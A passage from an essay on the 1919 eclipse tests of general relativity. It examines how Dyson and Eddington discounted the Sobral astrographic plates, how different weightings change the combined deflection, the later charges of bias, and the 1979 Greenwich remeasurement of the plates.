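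An entry on the Greenwich data sheets, apparently in Dyson's handwriting, rejects the astrographic plates and gives the 4-inch figure as "the result of the Sobral expedition". Crispino and Kennefick write that Dyson made the decision in consultation with Davidson, and that the two men relied on Davidson's judgement in the field. The published extracts give no date for the entry. The decision may not have been quite final, since Dyson's first draft of the report still averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes until Eddington objected on 21 October. The Royal Society received the finished paper on 30 October. Dyson, Crommelin and Eddington presented the results on 6 November, and the full account was published on 27 April 1920.

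There was reason to distrust the astrographic plates before any result was known, but the decision to discount them came after two results were in. If the blurred telescope had given 1.75, Dyson would probably have reported it as weak support rather than discounting it. He did something similar with the part of the actual result that agreed, writing in the Sobral section of the 1920 account that the astrographic plates supported the 4-inch plates in so far as they showed "considerable outward deflection", but that they had much less weight. This use of the plates is defensible, because a telescope with a doubtful scale may still show that stars moved outwards without showing how far. But it is also what we would expect from someone who kept the part of a result that agreed and discounted the rest.

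The exclusion was very well documented. Dyson and colleagues printed the deflection, scale and orientation from each of the 18 comparisons, along with the measured shifts of the five stars on which the result mainly depended (four on plate 15, which lacks one of them). Readers could therefore restore the astrographic result at any weight they liked. In *Relativity and Eclipses*, Earman and Glymour (1980) used the plate-by-plate values to calculate a standard deviation of about 0.48 arcseconds, which the astronomers had not stated (though they counted the 18 comparisons as 18 plates, when there were only 16). Nobody could make the same calculation for Y and Z.

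### The spare lens becomes the main result

The British astronomers did something with their telescopes similar to what clinical researchers call outcome switching. In a clinical trial, researchers name in advance the one measurement that will decide whether a treatment worked, which they call the primary outcome. Outcome switching means promoting a different measurement after seeing the data. Other researchers distrust it because someone with several measurements to choose from can often find one that gives the result they want.

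The organisers had planned the test around the astrographic lenses. Dyson's 1917 proposal relied on photographs taken with the Greenwich astrographic at a 1905 eclipse, and he expected an instrument of this kind to record twelve stars. When the organisers met in May and June 1918, they assigned each party one astrographic lens and nothing else. Aloysius Cortie, a Jesuit astronomer, later suggested adding the 4-inch lens, which he had used at an eclipse in Sweden in 1914. Dyson and colleagues write that the observers took it to Brazil "as an auxiliary".

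Cortie's instrument looked like a backup. Its plate holders had room for eight plates, each so small that the observers had to turn the camera 45 degrees to fit seven stars on it. The organisers had considered larger plates but had no time to alter the camera. The lens's mirror had a mounting built for European latitudes, so they bolted it to a wooden wedge to make it work near the equator and reversed its clock for the southern hemisphere. The improvised mounting tracked the sky smoothly through 28-second exposures, while the larger mirror failed.

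There is a good case for the switch. Both telescopes measured the same quantity, so the astronomers did not change the question. The 4-inch images were visibly better before anyone measured them. Greenwich also measured the 4-inch plates in both directions, which it did not do for the astrographic plates, and got 2.06 arcseconds from the right ascensions and 1.94 from the declinations. These two results are nearly independent, and they would be unlikely to agree if a serious change of scale had gone undetected.

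It is less clear that the astronomers had chosen the 4-inch before they saw its result. The conclusion of the 1920 account implies that they had ("it was recognised that these would prove to be much the most trustworthy"), but does not specify who recognised this or when. Eddington told the British Association in September 1919 that the Brazilian plates should settle the question, but the passage Earman and Glymour quote does not distinguish between the two telescopes in Brazil. If everyone had already agreed to trust the 4-inch alone, Eddington would have had little reason to spend September trying to reconcile his plates with the astrographic's half deflection.

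Crommelin and Davidson could have removed the doubt in the field. By 5 June they had developed every plate and could compare the two sets by eye. If they had then written in the diary that the 4-inch plates would decide the result, whatever the astrographic plates gave, the switch would have been based only on image quality. They had an excellent reason to write this, but no convention at the time required it.

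### From the full report to two numbers

Dyson disclosed the third telescope's results at the joint meeting on 6 November. In the record that Earman and Glymour quote, he gave 0.97 arcseconds with the scale taken from the plates themselves and 1.40 with a scale from elsewhere. (Lemos reports the first figure as 0.98.) Dyson then gave 1.98 from "the much better plates" and said there could be no doubt about Einstein's prediction. Eddington followed with 1.6 from Principe.

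So the audience had both astrographic figures and the reason for discounting them, but little means of judging either. Sir Joseph Thomson, the physicist who chaired the meeting, more or less admitted this when he said, "It is difficult for the audience to weigh fully the meaning of the figures." He added that Dyson and Eddington had studied the material carefully and regarded it as decisive. Several people objected to the theory or proposed other causes for the shift. Earman and Glymour found no record of anyone asking why Dyson had set one telescope aside.

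Readers had to wait nearly six months for the plate-by-plate table they needed to ask informed questions, and by then the newspapers had already made Einstein famous. The printed account was detailed enough for serious checking, and at least one reader checked it. In the summer of 1920 Louis Bauer, an American who had observed the same eclipse from West Africa to look for magnetic effects, sent Dyson a long list of suspected errors. Dyson replied, in a letter quoted in *Not Only Because of Theory*, that the list had rather alarmed him but that he could not believe there was a serious mistake.

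The astronomers also offered photographic prints to colleagues who wished to "assure themselves of the quality of the photographs". This was generous, but the plate they reproduced in their account came from the 4-inch telescope, as did the copies that Dyson sent to leading astronomers, several of whom wrote back to praise the sharp images. Nobody disputed the quality of the 4-inch plates. To judge the exclusion, a colleague would have needed to see the excluded plates, ideally with one beside plate W or X from Principe.

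Each retelling left out more of the astrographic evidence. The body of the account gives four astrographic figures, from 0.86 to 1.52 arcseconds, along with the values behind them. Its conclusion gives one figure, and Eddington's later books give none. Earman and Glymour found that from 1920, beginning with the preface to the second edition of his *Report on the relativity theory of gravitation*, Eddington gave the results of the expeditions as 1.98 from Sobral and 1.61 from Principe. His wording matches Dyson's entry on the data sheets, which gave the 4-inch figure as the result of the whole Sobral expedition. A reader who sees only one number for each place has no reason to suspect that Sobral had two telescopes.

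In at least one of these books, written for general readers, Eddington says that the Sobral astrographic plates pointed to the half deflection and explains at some length why he distrusted them, so Earman and Glymour overstate when they say that he never mentioned those results in the books. But he gives no figure for them there, so his readers could not weigh this contrary result against the other two. For some years his books were the most widely read in English on relativity, and Earman and Glymour think this is why most English-speaking physicists who followed the subject believed that the eclipse had given an unequivocal answer.

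## How the weights given to each telescope change the result

Dyson and colleagues ranked the three telescopes only in words and never published a combined figure. A reader who wants one has to choose numerical weights, and plausible choices give results from 1.27 to 1.93 arcseconds.

### Weighting by uncertainty

Inverse-variance weighting, the standard method, weights each result in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the result's standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95 percent within two. Dividing a probable error by 0.6745 converts it to a standard deviation, so the published 0.12 arcseconds for the 4-inch telescope becomes 0.18, and the 0.30 for Principe becomes 0.45.

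The Principe uncertainty is 2.5 times as large, so the 4-inch result gets 2.5², or 6.25, times the weight:

(6.25 × 1.98 + 1 × 1.61) / 7.25 = 1.93 arcseconds

The combined value has an uncertainty of 0.17, which is one divided by the square root of the sum of the weights (1/σ²). Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody get the same answer.

The square in the formula comes from the way random errors cancel. When an astronomer averages four equally good measurements, those that are too high partly offset those that are too low, and the average has half the uncertainty of a single measurement. A result with half the uncertainty therefore gets four times the weight. The errors cancel this way only if they are random and independent, so that the error in one measurement doesn't help predict the error in the next. The method also requires a correct estimate of each σ.

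On these figures, the 4-inch result is 6.2 standard deviations above the half deflection, a gap that random error would almost never produce, and 1.3 standard deviations above the full deflection. Earman and Glymour put the chance of a result at least that high at about one in ten if Einstein was right, so their description of 1.98 as "significantly above even Einstein's value" is too strong. The Principe result is 0.3 standard deviations below the full deflection and 1.6 above the half, so it favours Einstein's prediction without ruling out the Newtonian one.

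Earman and Glymour argue that the 4-inch result supports Einstein not much better than the Principe result supports Newton, since the 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations from Einstein's prediction and the Principe result is (by their rounding) 1.7 from Newton's. The comparison is correct but incomplete, because the Principe result is also compatible with Einstein's prediction, while the 4-inch result is not compatible with Newton's.

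### Adding the third telescope

The astronomers published no probable error for the Sobral astrographic, so anyone who wants to include it has to supply an uncertainty. Earman and Glymour give a figure of 0.48 arcseconds, which measures how widely the results from individual plates scatter. Using that figure in the formula gives the astrographic 11 percent of the total weight and lowers the combined value to 1.82 arcseconds.

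Earman and Glymour wrote that the best estimate from all three instruments would have to lie between the Newtonian value and Einstein's, but they did not do the calculation. Their own standard deviations give an estimate slightly above Einstein's value. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody point out that including the discordant telescope in this way improves the agreement with general relativity.

However, 0.48 is the uncertainty of a single plate, and the telescope's result is an average of sixteen. If the plates' errors were random and independent, the average's uncertainty would be smaller by a factor of √16, or four, which gives 0.12. The astrographic would then outweigh the other two telescopes together and lower the combined value to 1.27.

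| Uncertainty given to the astrographic | Its share of the weight | Combined deflection | Standard deviations from 1.75 | Standard deviations from 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% | 1.93 ± 0.17 | 1 above | 6 above |
| 0.90 (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody) | 3% | 1.90 ± 0.16 | 1 above | 6 above |
| 0.48 (scatter of single plates) | 11% | 1.82 ± 0.16 | 0.4 above | 6 above |
| 0.12 (scatter divided by √16) | 66% | 1.27 ± 0.10 | 5 below | 4 above |

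Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody correctly say that Earman and Glymour confuse the scatter of a set of measurements with the uncertainty of their mean. Earman and Glymour judged the two astrographic telescopes to be "of about equal weight" by comparing 0.44 for Principe, the uncertainty of a mean, with 0.48 for Sobral, the scatter of single results.

The textbook correction, dividing the scatter by the square root of the number of plates, gives the low result more weight, which helps Earman and Glymour's side of the argument. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody don't make that correction. They use 0.90, which is also a scatter, from their own refit of the five brightest stars, and argue that unknown errors common to all the plates make it impossible to derive a proper uncertainty for the mean. That is reasonable, but their conclusion that "all possible combinations strongly prefer" Einstein's value then depends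 on a judgement about those errors. The last row of the table is also a possible combination, and it is slightly closer to the Newtonian value than to Einstein's.

The astronomers of 1919 also used both kinds of figure, for a single plate and for the mean. In his summary for *Nature*, Crommelin used the disagreements between individual results to put the astrographic's probable error at about 0.3 arcseconds, which is the figure for one plate (0.48 × 0.6745 = 0.32). The 1920 account describes the result of 0.93 as discordant "by an amount much beyond the limits of its accidental error". That wording makes better sense if "accidental error" means the probable error of the mean, about 0.08.

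### What scatter leaves out

Judged by scatter alone, the three telescopes would be almost equally precise. The table takes the scatter for the 4-inch and Principe telescopes from Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, and the scatter for the Sobral astrographic from Earman and Glymour, all in arcseconds.

| Telescope | Scatter of single results | Number of results | Scatter ÷ √number | Uncertainty of the mean from the 1920 account |
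|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 0.33 | 7 plates | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Principe astrographic | 0.22 | 4 comparisons of 2 plates | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.48 | 16 plates | 0.12 | none stated |

Judged by scatter alone, the three results have equal uncertainties and so get equal weights. The combined result is then the plain average of 1.98, 1.61 and 0.93, which is 1.51. Taking the plain average here gives the same answer as assuming that every error was random, though it may look like a refusal to judge between the telescopes. The 1.27 in the earlier table treats the telescopes less evenly, because it uses the larger, more cautious uncertainties for the 4-inch and Principe but only the random error for the Sobral astrographic.

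Eddington published a probable error of 0.30 arcseconds for his own plates, although his four comparisons agreed so well that scatter alone would have given about 0.07. He looked at how badly the individual stars fitted and estimated a probable error of 0.38 for any one comparison. Four independent comparisons would have halved that to 0.19, but his four came from only two eclipse plates, so he allowed 0.25. He allowed another 0.14 for the uncertainty in the scale, which affected all four results equally. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.29, and he rounded this up to 0.30.

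If Eddington had taken a hundred clear plates, the 0.25 would have shrunk to almost nothing and the 0.14 would have remained. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, a guide for physicists, defines systematic errors by this property: they do not depend on the number of observations. If each plate has a random error σ and all of them share an error τ, the uncertainty of the average of N plates is

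√(σ²/N + τ²)

and only the first term falls as N grows. In the extreme case, where the shared error is much larger than the random one, *A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models handling data inconsistency* (2016) shows that N measurements have the statistical weight of a single one. The plates cannot supply τ either. As *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) explains, there is no way to estimate a shared systematic error from the data it affects, and a test of how well the measurements agree with one another will not detect it.

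The same thing can happen in an AI safety evaluation. If a faulty testing tool makes a model fail tasks it could otherwise do, a thousand runs will give a very precise score that is far too low.

Random and systematic error are not always clearly distinct, as *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* also notes. Eddington's scale error began as random scatter among his five pairs of check plates. More check plates would have reduced it, but it would have stayed the same however many eclipse plates he took.

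### Which kind of error the Sobral astrographic had

Dyson's team used a single scale term to calculate the deflection from all sixteen plates. An error of 0.15 millimetres in the focal length implied by that term would shift every plate's deflection by about 0.1 arcseconds in the same direction. Switching to the team's alternative scale moves the average by 0.59 arcseconds, about five times the random uncertainty of 0.12. Even perfect agreement among the plates would not rule out an error of that size.

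Even the random part was probably larger than 0.12, because the results were not independent. The Greenwich team made eighteen comparisons using only nine of the July plates. For example, they compared one July plate with eclipse plates 2, 3 and 4, so any flaw in it affected all three results.

The combined value is very sensitive to the size of the shared error in the Sobral astrographic. With no shared error, the three telescopes give 1.27 arcseconds. An error of 0.05 raises that to 1.31, halfway between the two predictions. An error of 0.3, about half the difference that switching scales made to the team's value, is enough to raise it to 1.72, close to Einstein's prediction. The full difference, 0.59, gives 1.86.

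The 4-inch telescope's result rules out the Newtonian half deflection, but it is a little above the full deflection Einstein predicted, so the conclusion also depends on how much weight the astrographic's lower result gets. If the astrographic had only random error, its 0.93 arcseconds would be almost seven standard deviations below Einstein's prediction, and would be about as strong evidence against general relativity as the 4-inch result is against the Newtonian value.

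The two Sobral results differ by 1.05 arcseconds, nearly five times their combined uncertainty of 0.22 if the astrographic's errors were purely random. The telescopes stood at the same site and photographed the same stars during the same five minutes, so at least one of them must have had a large systematic error. A weighted average is inappropriate here because it would combine a good measurement with a bad one, and the resulting 1.27 arcseconds is far from what either telescope recorded.

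The astronomers needed evidence beyond the size of the disagreement to tell which telescope was at fault. Most of that evidence counted against the astrographic telescope. For example, it had lost focus, and Crispino and Kennefick point out that its low result required a large change of magnification.

The 4-inch plates passed a test that does not depend on the number of plates. Gravity shifts the stars nearest the Sun most, whereas an error of scale shifts the farthest stars most. Dyson and colleagues found that the star with the largest predicted shift, 0.88 arcseconds, had moved 1.02, and that the two with the smallest, 0.32 and 0.33, had moved 0.20 and 0.32. They acknowledged that the test was rough, but the shifts follow the pattern that gravity would produce.

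The Principe result is harder to defend. William Wallace Campbell, the director of the Lick Observatory in California, pointed out in 1923 that Eddington gave it considerable weight although the Principe images were worse than those on the discounted Sobral plates. "The logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear," he wrote. Eddington had already replied to this objection in the 1920 account. He conceded that the Sobral plates showed more stars and probably had better images, but thought the number of stars less important because the problem was "mainly a question of systematic error". He had measured his scale separately and could estimate the probable error from its effect at 0.14, whereas nobody had measured the scale of the Sobral astrographic during the eclipse. His answer is good if his check plates gave the right scale for the afternoon of the eclipse, but otherwise the Principe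 result also has an unknown systematic error.

### Dyson's draft average

In his first draft of the report, which *Not Only Because of Theory* quotes from the Greenwich archive, Dyson averaged the two Sobral results that he later kept apart. He got 1.83 arcseconds and described this as "very close to the value required by Einstein's theory". That average requires giving the 4-inch result of 1.98 about six times the weight of the astrographic result of 0.93. This is close to the ratio of seven to one that follows from standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.48, so the draft gave the astrographic roughly the weight of a single plate.

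Eddington told Dyson in a letter of 21 October 1919 that he disliked the combination, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He thought that both results had probable errors below 0.1 arcseconds, which made them "manifestly discordant". He also thought it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with one that agreed "and so obtain still better agreement". The average would have a probable error of about 0.20, which he felt did not do justice to the results. The published account reports the two telescopes separately.

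This exchange is hard to reconcile with the idea that Eddington picked the data that brought the answer closest to Einstein's. Eddington believed in the theory and Dyson was sceptical of it, yet Dyson's average was only 0.08 arcseconds from the prediction, while Eddington argued for reporting 1.98, which was 0.23 away. Eddington also recognised that two errors in opposite directions had happened to cancel in the draft, so the result's closeness to the predicted 1.75 was no evidence that either measurement was sound.

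The letter does not clear him entirely, though. He called Einstein's value "the truth" about two weeks before the astronomers presented their final results, so he had evidently made up his mind. Someone who favoured Einstein might also have wanted more than a result near 1.75. The expeditions had to distinguish the full deflection from the half, and leaving out the astrographic helped with this. Dyson's 1.83, with a probable error of 0.20, was just under five probable errors above the Newtonian value, while the 4-inch result alone was more than nine above it. Separating the telescopes therefore moved the Sobral figure away from Einstein's prediction but made the case against the Newtonian value look almost twice as strong.

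The letter also does not explain why Dyson had come to distrust the astrographic telescope. It shows only that, by late October, Eddington would not use that telescope to improve the agreement.

### When a low weight amounts to an exclusion

Adding a result to an average shifts the average by the result's share of the weight multiplied by its distance from the average of the others. The Sobral astrographic telescope's result of 0.93 arcseconds is 1.00 arcsecond below the combined value from the other two telescopes, so giving it 3 percent of the weight lowers the answer by 0.03. The combined value is uncertain by 0.17, so this is practically the same as leaving the telescope out.

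An analyst can therefore exclude a result without appearing to, by giving it a large enough uncertainty. An uncertainty of 1.7 arcseconds would cut the Sobral astrographic's share of the weight to about 1 percent. All the plates would still be in the calculation, and the outcome would seem to follow automatically from the formula, but the analyst would have decided it by choosing the uncertainty. That choice needs the same justification as discarding the plates. The analyst needs a reason to believe in an error of that size, other than the result's disagreement with the rest.

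Dyson and colleagues had such a reason and printed it along with the plate-by-plate results, but they did not print an uncertainty. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* recommends stating random and systematic errors separately, and the astronomers had the numbers to do so. They could have reported 0.93 arcseconds with a random probable error of about 0.08, and added that the unknown scale might raise the figure by 0.6. Readers would then have known that the plates agreed fairly well and that the objection to them was almost entirely about the scale.

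## The charge of bias and the later reanalyses

Most modern suspicion of the eclipse result goes back to a 1980 paper by Earman and Glymour. They did not think doubts about scale justified discounting the plates from the Sobral astrographic telescope, because they considered Eddington's plates from Principe just as doubtful. The Royal Greenwich Observatory had published a new measurement of the Sobral plates in 1979, but hardly anyone noticed it.

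### The case against the astronomers

Earman and Glymour first compared the two astrographic telescopes, putting the standard deviation at 0.444 arcseconds for Principe and 0.48 for Sobral. The Sobral plates showed more stars and had slightly better images, but Principe had the advantage of check plates, so they judged the two sets of measurements about equal in weight. The astronomers nevertheless kept the Principe result, which supported Einstein, and dismissed the Sobral one, which did not. Earman and Glymour found it "hard to see decisive grounds for dismissing one set but not the other".

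Earman and Glymour also objected to how Dyson and Eddington framed the test, calling it "a false trichotomy". Both men told audiences that the eclipse could show no deflection, the half deflection or the full deflection, but neither argued in print that these were the only possibilities. With only those three options, a result of 1.98 has to count for Einstein, because his prediction of 1.75 is the nearest. Earman and Glymour argue that the evidence for his figure is much weaker if the true value could also lie between the two predictions or above them both.

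Earman and Glymour pointed to Eddington's own words as evidence of a motive. He admitted in one of his books that he was "not altogether unbiased", and he told the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar that he would not have planned the expeditions himself, because he was already convinced of the theory. He was also a Quaker who had argued publicly against shunning German scientists after the war. In December 1919 he wrote to Einstein that the result was "the best possible thing that could have happened between England and Germany". Earman and Glymour offered this political motive only as a suspicion. They thought Dyson "more judicious", because he did not cite Principe as evidence and wanted astronomers to repeat the test at the next two eclipses.

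Earman and Glymour also think the selection of plates had consequences beyond the eclipse. General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity shifts the lines in its spectrum slightly towards the red. Before 1919 only a few lines seemed to fit, and nobody claimed to have confirmed the effect. Within a year of the eclipse announcement, several researchers reported finding it. In Earman and Glymour's account, the spectroscopists now believed the theory and so were willing to throw out the lines that disagreed. If that is right, discounting the eclipse plates that didn't fit the theory made it easier to discount spectral lines that didn't fit it either.

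### Earlier doubts and harsher versions

Campbell had already raised the complaint about consistency in 1923, when he wrote that the logic of trusting Principe over the Sobral astrographic did not seem "entirely clear". Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody suggest that he may only have been stressing how much the 1919 results needed confirmation, which his own expedition had gone to Australia to provide. But Campbell compared the two sets of images and then questioned why the worse set got more weight, so his remark is hard to read as anything other than criticism.

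Campbell had faced a similar choice. His colleague Heber Curtis had photographed the 1918 eclipse with borrowed lenses, and in July 1919 Campbell told the Royal Astronomical Society that Curtis's measurements ruled out Einstein's larger value. Curtis, who expected relativity to "go into the discard" within ten years, later drafted a report that gave a deflection of 0.74 arcseconds from these plates and some older ones. He called the result indecisive but wanted to publish it "simply as a matter of record". Campbell meanwhile found that the star images were doubled and that Curtis had made many arithmetical mistakes, and he never published anything from the plates. His reasons were good and resemble Dyson's, but readers in the 1920s had no figures with which to judge them. Earman and Glymour had to reconstruct the episode from private letters.

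Erwin Freundlich's group of German astronomers at Potsdam attacked the 1919 analysis after their own eclipse plates gave a light deflection well above Einstein's prediction. They did so loudly and publicly, even in Einstein's presence, according to *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026). Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody dismiss the group as inexperienced in this kind of measurement, whereas the historian Klaus Hentschel complains that Kennefick's 2019 book on the eclipse does not cite his detailed study of Freundlich's critique. However, the group's dispute was about how to calibrate a telescope, and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found nobody before 1980 who claimed that bias had affected the choice of data.

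That year the physicist Francis Everitt made the charge more bluntly than Earman and Glymour did. He wrote that the astronomers had approached their work "with a determination to prove Einstein right", and that they had thrown out a "very-reliable looking" measurement of 0.93 ± 0.05 arcseconds. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody note that he did not explain where the 0.05 came from. That figure is smaller than the uncertainty the scatter of the plates would give even if every error were random, so his version makes the discounted result look far stronger than it was.

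The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch brought the story to a wider audience in *The Golem* (1993). They wrote that Eddington and Dyson "did their own throwing out and ignoring of discrepancies", but their argument was that no single experiment settles a scientific question, and it did not depend on any claim of fakery. Later writers were less careful and made charges that Earman and Glymour had not. The historian John Waller concluded that Eddington "serves to debase the whole scientific enterprise", and *Not Only Because of Theory* quotes an online reviewer of Waller's book who had learned from it that Eddington was "a dab hand at faking results".

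### Why keep Principe?

Eddington answered the question of consistency in the 1920 account, sixty years before Earman and Glymour raised it. He argued that he knew the scale of his plates independently and that the temperature on Principe had hardly changed. Plates W and X showed only five stars, but these included the two whose predicted shifts differed most, and he thought the extra stars on the Sobral plates "play a passive part". He added that the clear sky at Sobral must have overexposed the brightest stars, which were the ones that mattered, making the centres of their images harder to find.

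The point about the stars is a good one, because Greenwich itself relied on just five stars to get 0.93, so Sobral's advantage of twelve stars to five was smaller than it looked. The point about overexposure is weaker. *Not Only Because of Theory* remarks that it is not clear Eddington ever checked whether the Sobral plates were overexposed.

Earman and Glymour knew these arguments and rejected them. They reasoned that any systematic error at Sobral must have appeared as a change of focus. Since the Sobral images were still less blurred than those from Principe, they saw no reason to think the Sobral result less reliable. This assumes that more blur means a larger scale error, but that depends on what caused the blur. Thin cloud spreads out a star's image without changing the telescope's focal length, whereas the Sun's heat on the optics may change the scale as well as the sharpness. A plate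 blurred by heat can therefore have a less certain scale than a blurrier plate taken through cloud.

Eddington's defence of his Principe plates has a different weakness. When he asked what grounds there were for trusting them, he set aside their agreement with "the far superior determination with the 4-inch lens", which he evidently took for granted as a reason. It is fair to trust a poor instrument because it agrees with a better one, but if the Principe result was kept for that reason, it cannot also count as independent support for the 4-inch result. A Principe result that disagreed would have been much less likely to be kept. Eddington did have other reasons for trusting his plates, so the Principe result loses only some of its independence.

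Kennefick, who defends the expeditions on almost every other point, accepts that Eddington's bias may have made him "especially anxious to extract a result" from plates that another astronomer might have given up on. This seems to be the best-founded part of the case against Eddington, but it concerns the Principe result, which he kept and which matters less to the conclusion than the result Dyson discounted. An astronomer who wanted to treat the two astrographic telescopes alike could have dropped both, leaving the 4-inch result of 1.98 arcseconds, which excludes the half deflection on its own. Earman and Glymour think Dyson did this at the joint meeting, because he announced his conclusion without mentioning the Principe figure. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that the only evidence of Dyson's opinion of the Principe result in the record of the meeting is that he agreed to co-author the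 account that included it.

### Who made the decision

Kennefick's main reply to the charge of bias is that Eddington is the wrong person to accuse. The handwriting on the data sheets and the letters of October 1919 indicate that Dyson decided to discount the Sobral astrographic plates and that Eddington took no part. *Not Only Because of Theory* adds a small piece of evidence. Eddington mentions in his letter of 21 October that he has just bought a season railway ticket, so he had probably not been travelling to Greenwich in the weeks before.

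Dyson did not share Eddington's faith in relativity. In March 1920 he wrote to Frank Schlesinger, director of the Yale observatory, "The result was contrary to my expectations". Eddington told the mathematician Hermann Weyl the same year that Dyson had been very sceptical of the theory when he organised the expeditions. Kennefick also doubts that Eddington could have swayed Dyson, who was senior to Eddington and, at the time, about as famous.

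Eddington was also less certain beforehand than the usual story suggests. In December 1918 he wrote to Weyl that the failure to find the predicted redshift was "rather a severe blow" to people who, like him, found relativity attractive, and he wondered whether Weyl's rival theory might avoid the problem. In September 1919 he told the British Association that the plates he had measured so far showed a deflection between the two predictions, and that he hoped the larger one would prove correct.

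This evidence makes deliberate fudging very unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the theory did not influence the decision, because Dyson knew both predictions and both Sobral results when he made it, and a sceptic can be impressed when a good set of plates gives a result close to a number he did not expect. A review of Kennefick's book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes Dyson, not Eddington, as the one who "forcefully pushed" the interpretation that most clearly favoured Einstein. Kennefick treats whether the decision was sound as a separate question from why it was made.

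The philosopher Samuel Schindler thinks Kennefick's defence fails altogether, calling his arguments "simply ineffective against Earman and Glymour's critique" (quoted by Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody). He has a point about who made the decision, because if two similar instruments deserved equal treatment, they deserved it from Dyson as much as from Eddington. But Kennefick also has an argument about the instrument itself. When the magnification was assumed to be constant during the eclipse, the same plates gave 1.52, so anyone who accepted the low figure also had to accept that the telescope had not worked properly.

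Schindler argues in *Theory-laden experimentation* (2013) that scientists may reasonably let a theory guide their judgement of which data to trust, even when those data are supposed to test the theory. When an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, for example, physicists suspected the equipment because relativity had succeeded so often before. Schindler includes the 1919 eclipse among his examples of scientists settling a conflict between data sets in this way. He requires that the theory have independent support and that it guide only where researchers search harder for errors, not whether they find any.

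By that standard, even an astronomer who did consult Einstein's prediction may have acted rationally. General relativity already explained a long-standing anomaly in Mercury's orbit, predicting an extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century where astronomers had observed 45 ± 5. But astronomers had not found the redshift it predicted, so its independent support in 1919 was mixed. The search at Sobral also revealed a real fault, the loss of focus, which the observers had recorded before anyone measured a plate.

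The drawback of this approach is that nobody looks as hard for errors in the results that agree. Schindler concedes this but replies that any search for errors can stop too soon. In 1919 outsiders partly corrected this imbalance. Critics noticed that the stars on the 4-inch plates had not shifted directly away from the Sun, as the theory required. The American astronomer Henry Norris Russell reworked the published measurements, traced the discrepancy to a probable slight curve in the mirror, and confirmed the accuracy that Greenwich had stated.

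### Were there only three possible outcomes?

The astronomers' list of three outcomes affected how they described their result more than how they measured it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Heads I win tails you lose* (2015), treats the three hypotheses as values of 0, 0.87 and 1.75 arcseconds for a single quantity, the deflection at the Sun's limb. The Greenwich team solved for that quantity without restricting it to those values, so a reader can compare their estimate with any other prediction.

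The 4-inch result of 1.98 arcseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.18, has a 95 percent range of roughly 1.63 to 2.33. This rules out the Newtonian value and most of the values between it and Einstein's prediction, but it does not single out Einstein's 1.75. In 1922 the physicist G. Bertrand showed that a modified version of an older law of gravity could give a deflection of 2.0, which fits the 4-inch plates better than Einstein's figure. Earman and Glymour are right on this point, and Dyson claimed more than the plates could show when he said there could be "no doubt" that they confirmed Einstein's prediction.

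Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody defend the list as an ordinary way of testing a new theory with a measurement of limited precision. They argue that no other value had a strong theoretical basis at the time, and that Einstein's theory had no adjustable quantity that would have let him change his prediction. Bertrand's law, which he produced after the eclipse, did have one. A theory whose prediction is fixed in advance and falls within the measurement error deserves more credit than one whose author can adjust it afterwards.

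They go too far when they call the objection merely philosophical. A test can reject two of three listed values without establishing the third, and the difference matters to anyone who reads "confirmed" in a conclusion. When Cottingham, the clockmaker, asked what it would mean if the expedition found double the deflection, Dyson told him, "Eddington will go mad, and you will have to come home alone." Eddington, too, had recognised before he sailed that "some unknown cause of complication" might obscure the answer.

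### The plates measured again

In 1978 the Royal Greenwich Observatory began a new analysis of the Sobral plates to mark the coming centenary of Einstein's birth. Andrew Murray, who led its work on star positions, started the project and wrote the software. E. D. Clements measured the plates, and Geoffrey Harvey did the calculations and published them in 1979.

Most of the plates had survived. One eclipse plate and one comparison plate from the 4-inch telescope were missing, another of its eclipse plates was broken, and some of the astrographic plates had become discoloured. Many star images were not round enough for the observatory's automatic measuring machine, so Clements used a Zeiss Ascorecord. He centred each image in a small square grid, and the machine recorded its position in both directions.

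The method differed from the 1919 method in two ways that matter for the scale. Clements measured every plate separately and in both coordinates, including the right ascensions that Greenwich had skipped on the astrographic plates. Murray's software combined the comparison plates into a single set of star positions, so the calculation could compare each eclipse plate with all the comparison plates instead of one or two.

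The table gives the results in arcseconds, with standard deviations. *Not Only Because of Theory* reports the deflections, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Telescope | 1919 result | 1979 result | Standard deviations from 1.75 | Standard deviations from 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 | 1.4 above | 9 above |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.93, no error stated | 1.55 ± 0.34 | 0.6 below | 2 above |
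| Both together | none published | 1.87 ± 0.13 | 0.9 above | 8 above |

(The usual formula for combining two independent results would give an uncertainty of 0.10 for the last row, so Harvey's 0.13 is a little more cautious.)

The 4-inch result hardly changed, but the astrographic result rose by 0.62 arcseconds, and the two results no longer conflict. The difference between them fell from 1.05 arcseconds in 1919 to 0.35, which is about what one would expect from their errors. Harvey still called the astrographic figure "a weak result", and on its own it only mildly favours Einstein over Newton.

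Murray told Kennefick that the new measurements gave reasonable results even from the "inferior" astrographic images. He thought the trouble in 1919 came less from the quality of the images than from the method of calculation, which depended heavily on the scale. Dyson's team were right to distrust the figure of 0.93, but they blamed the Sun's heat on the mirror for a problem they had partly caused by measuring only one coordinate. Murray sympathized, since they had to do all the calculations by hand and needed short cuts.

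Kennefick notes that 1.55 is almost the same as 1.52, the alternative figure Dyson's team got by assuming a steady scale, and infers that this assumption was probably correct. The inference is plausible, but the near-match is not strong evidence for it. With an uncertainty of 0.34, the new result could easily have come out at 1.3 or 1.8, and even the old 0.93 is less than two standard deviations away. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that Harvey did not use exactly the same stars and plates as the 1920 account, so the figures are not fully comparable.

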